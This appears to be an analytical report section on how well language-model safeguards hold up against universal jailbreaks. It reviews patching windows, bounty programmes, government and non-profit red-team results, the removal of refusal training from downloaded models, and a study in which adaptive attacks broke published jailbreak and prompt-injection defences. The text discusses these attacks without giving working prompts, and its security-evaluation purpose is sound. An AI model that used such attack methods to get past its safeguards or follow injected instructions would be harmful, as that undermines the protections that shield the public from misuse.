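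Patching limits how long a successful method remains useful. Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public 30 days after the developer fixes the last one. Attackers then have a working method about one day in eleven if each fix takes three days, and one day in four if each fix takes ten.

Anthropic expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It says it knows of no public ones since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. More than 100 people a month take part in its bounty programme, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants and other testers found some privately, and Anthropic acknowledges that fixing these took longer than it had hoped. A jailbreak that someone finds and keeps secret would not appear in this record.

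A short gap in protection matters less if an attacker needs help over a long period. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so a way past the classifiers that works for a day would be of limited use. It accepts that this could be wrong, since an attacker might get a complete plan in one session.

The developer's odds can improve when an attacker needs many answers. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry. With three independent tries per step, the chance would rise to 52%.

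Real attempts aren't independent either. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be far more likely to succeed. A universal jailbreak keeps working until someone blocks it. But a million variations on a method that the filter reliably catches may all fail. The calculation shows why developers should limit attempts, but it can't predict how long a particular system will last.

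### How long testers need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the broadest official evidence. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. However, model developers concentrate their defences on biology, and the institute found it much easier to get answers to many other kinds of harmful request.

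The institute was still finding gaps in 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published by The Indian Express with New York Times reporting, describes how the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, because the tests involved different subjects.

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It ran 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with this method would cost more than $14,200.

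FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The search used public techniques that the developers could have prepared for, and it wasn't redesigned around each model's defences. As with the empty map of GPT-5-Mini, failing to find a bypass doesn't show that none exists.

An attacker who can use any of the four models needs only the easiest bypass. Results for the wider market are worse. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the London-based group Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. Of these models, 81 gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, and two passed provisionally.

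These counts may make the models look more alike than they are. If each model received all 627 requests and a single useful answer was enough to fail, a model with a 1% chance of giving a useful answer to each request would fail 99.8% of the time. The response rates are more informative. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers.

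Filters that run on a company's servers can't protect a model that people download. Users can switch the filters off and cheaply remove the model's refusal training, and the developer can't ban them or patch their copies. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, all 13 models altered this way failed.

The UK AI Security Institute expects strong safeguards on the most capable models to only delay misuse, because cheaper models eventually gain the same abilities. At the end of 2025, it put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. During that gap, governments and companies can prepare for wider access to the new abilities.

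### What counts as a bypass

These figures also depend on how harmful an answer must be to count. Cunningham and colleagues required half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, while FAR.AI required success on more than three-quarters of the requests in a field. A system could therefore have a universal jailbreak under only one of these definitions.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021. It would now get the lowest rating for the same output, because every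 security scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar scale for use across companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the group is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft for now.

Disputes about individual cases show why a shared scale would help. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek. Whether someone counting bypasses would include this case depends on whose judgement they accept.

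### The record of published defences

Defences often do well against a fixed list of old attacks and then fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes how this happened repeatedly with image classifiers. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

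The main exception was adversarial training in which the developers searched for new attacks at every stage. It made image classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of change used in training. Training on a fixed set of old attacks did not have this effect.

Nasr and colleagues then tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page to make an AI agent act against its user. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

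| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% with full knowledge of it |

One of the trained models let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A test that uses only automated attacks can therefore still overestimate a defence.

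### Were the defences weak, or is coverage impossible?

The failure of all twelve defences does not establish a general limit, because they were a selection of published methods, not a random sample of all possible defences. If they had been a random sample, it would be unlikely that more than about 22% of defences could withstand such attacks. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the study did not include Anthropic's much larger classifiers.

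Attacks succeed more than 90% of the time, which also points to weak defences. One would expect such a high rate if the defences had learned to recognise particular old attacks. An impossibility theorem about full coverage would explain why some harmful prompt always gets through, but not why attacks succeed so often. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with defensive prompts and those that worked on the same models without them.

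They also gave attackers advantages that a deployed system can withhold. The attackers had plenty of computing power and no risk of being banned, and when attacking filters they could see the confidence score after each attempt. This was deliberate, because the aim was to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much work it took. The results are therefore good evidence that these defences don't provide full coverage, but little evidence of how much work they would force an attacker to do.

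The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks even in systems that companies have spent years defending, so weak defences are a less complete explanation for those failures. Still, a few hours of expert work is little compared with the effort of breaking modern encryption. Nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose chatbot that is useful and has no bypass. It is therefore reasonable to expect one in the next system, but this doesn't establish that every possible system must have one. Certificates for image classifiers show that some defences can't fail within the region they cover.

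The institute's comparisons suggest that a system's resistance to attack depends most on how much work the company put into building, testing and deploying its safeguards. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). More work has made bypasses slower and harder to find, but no published test shows whether it could eventually remove them all.
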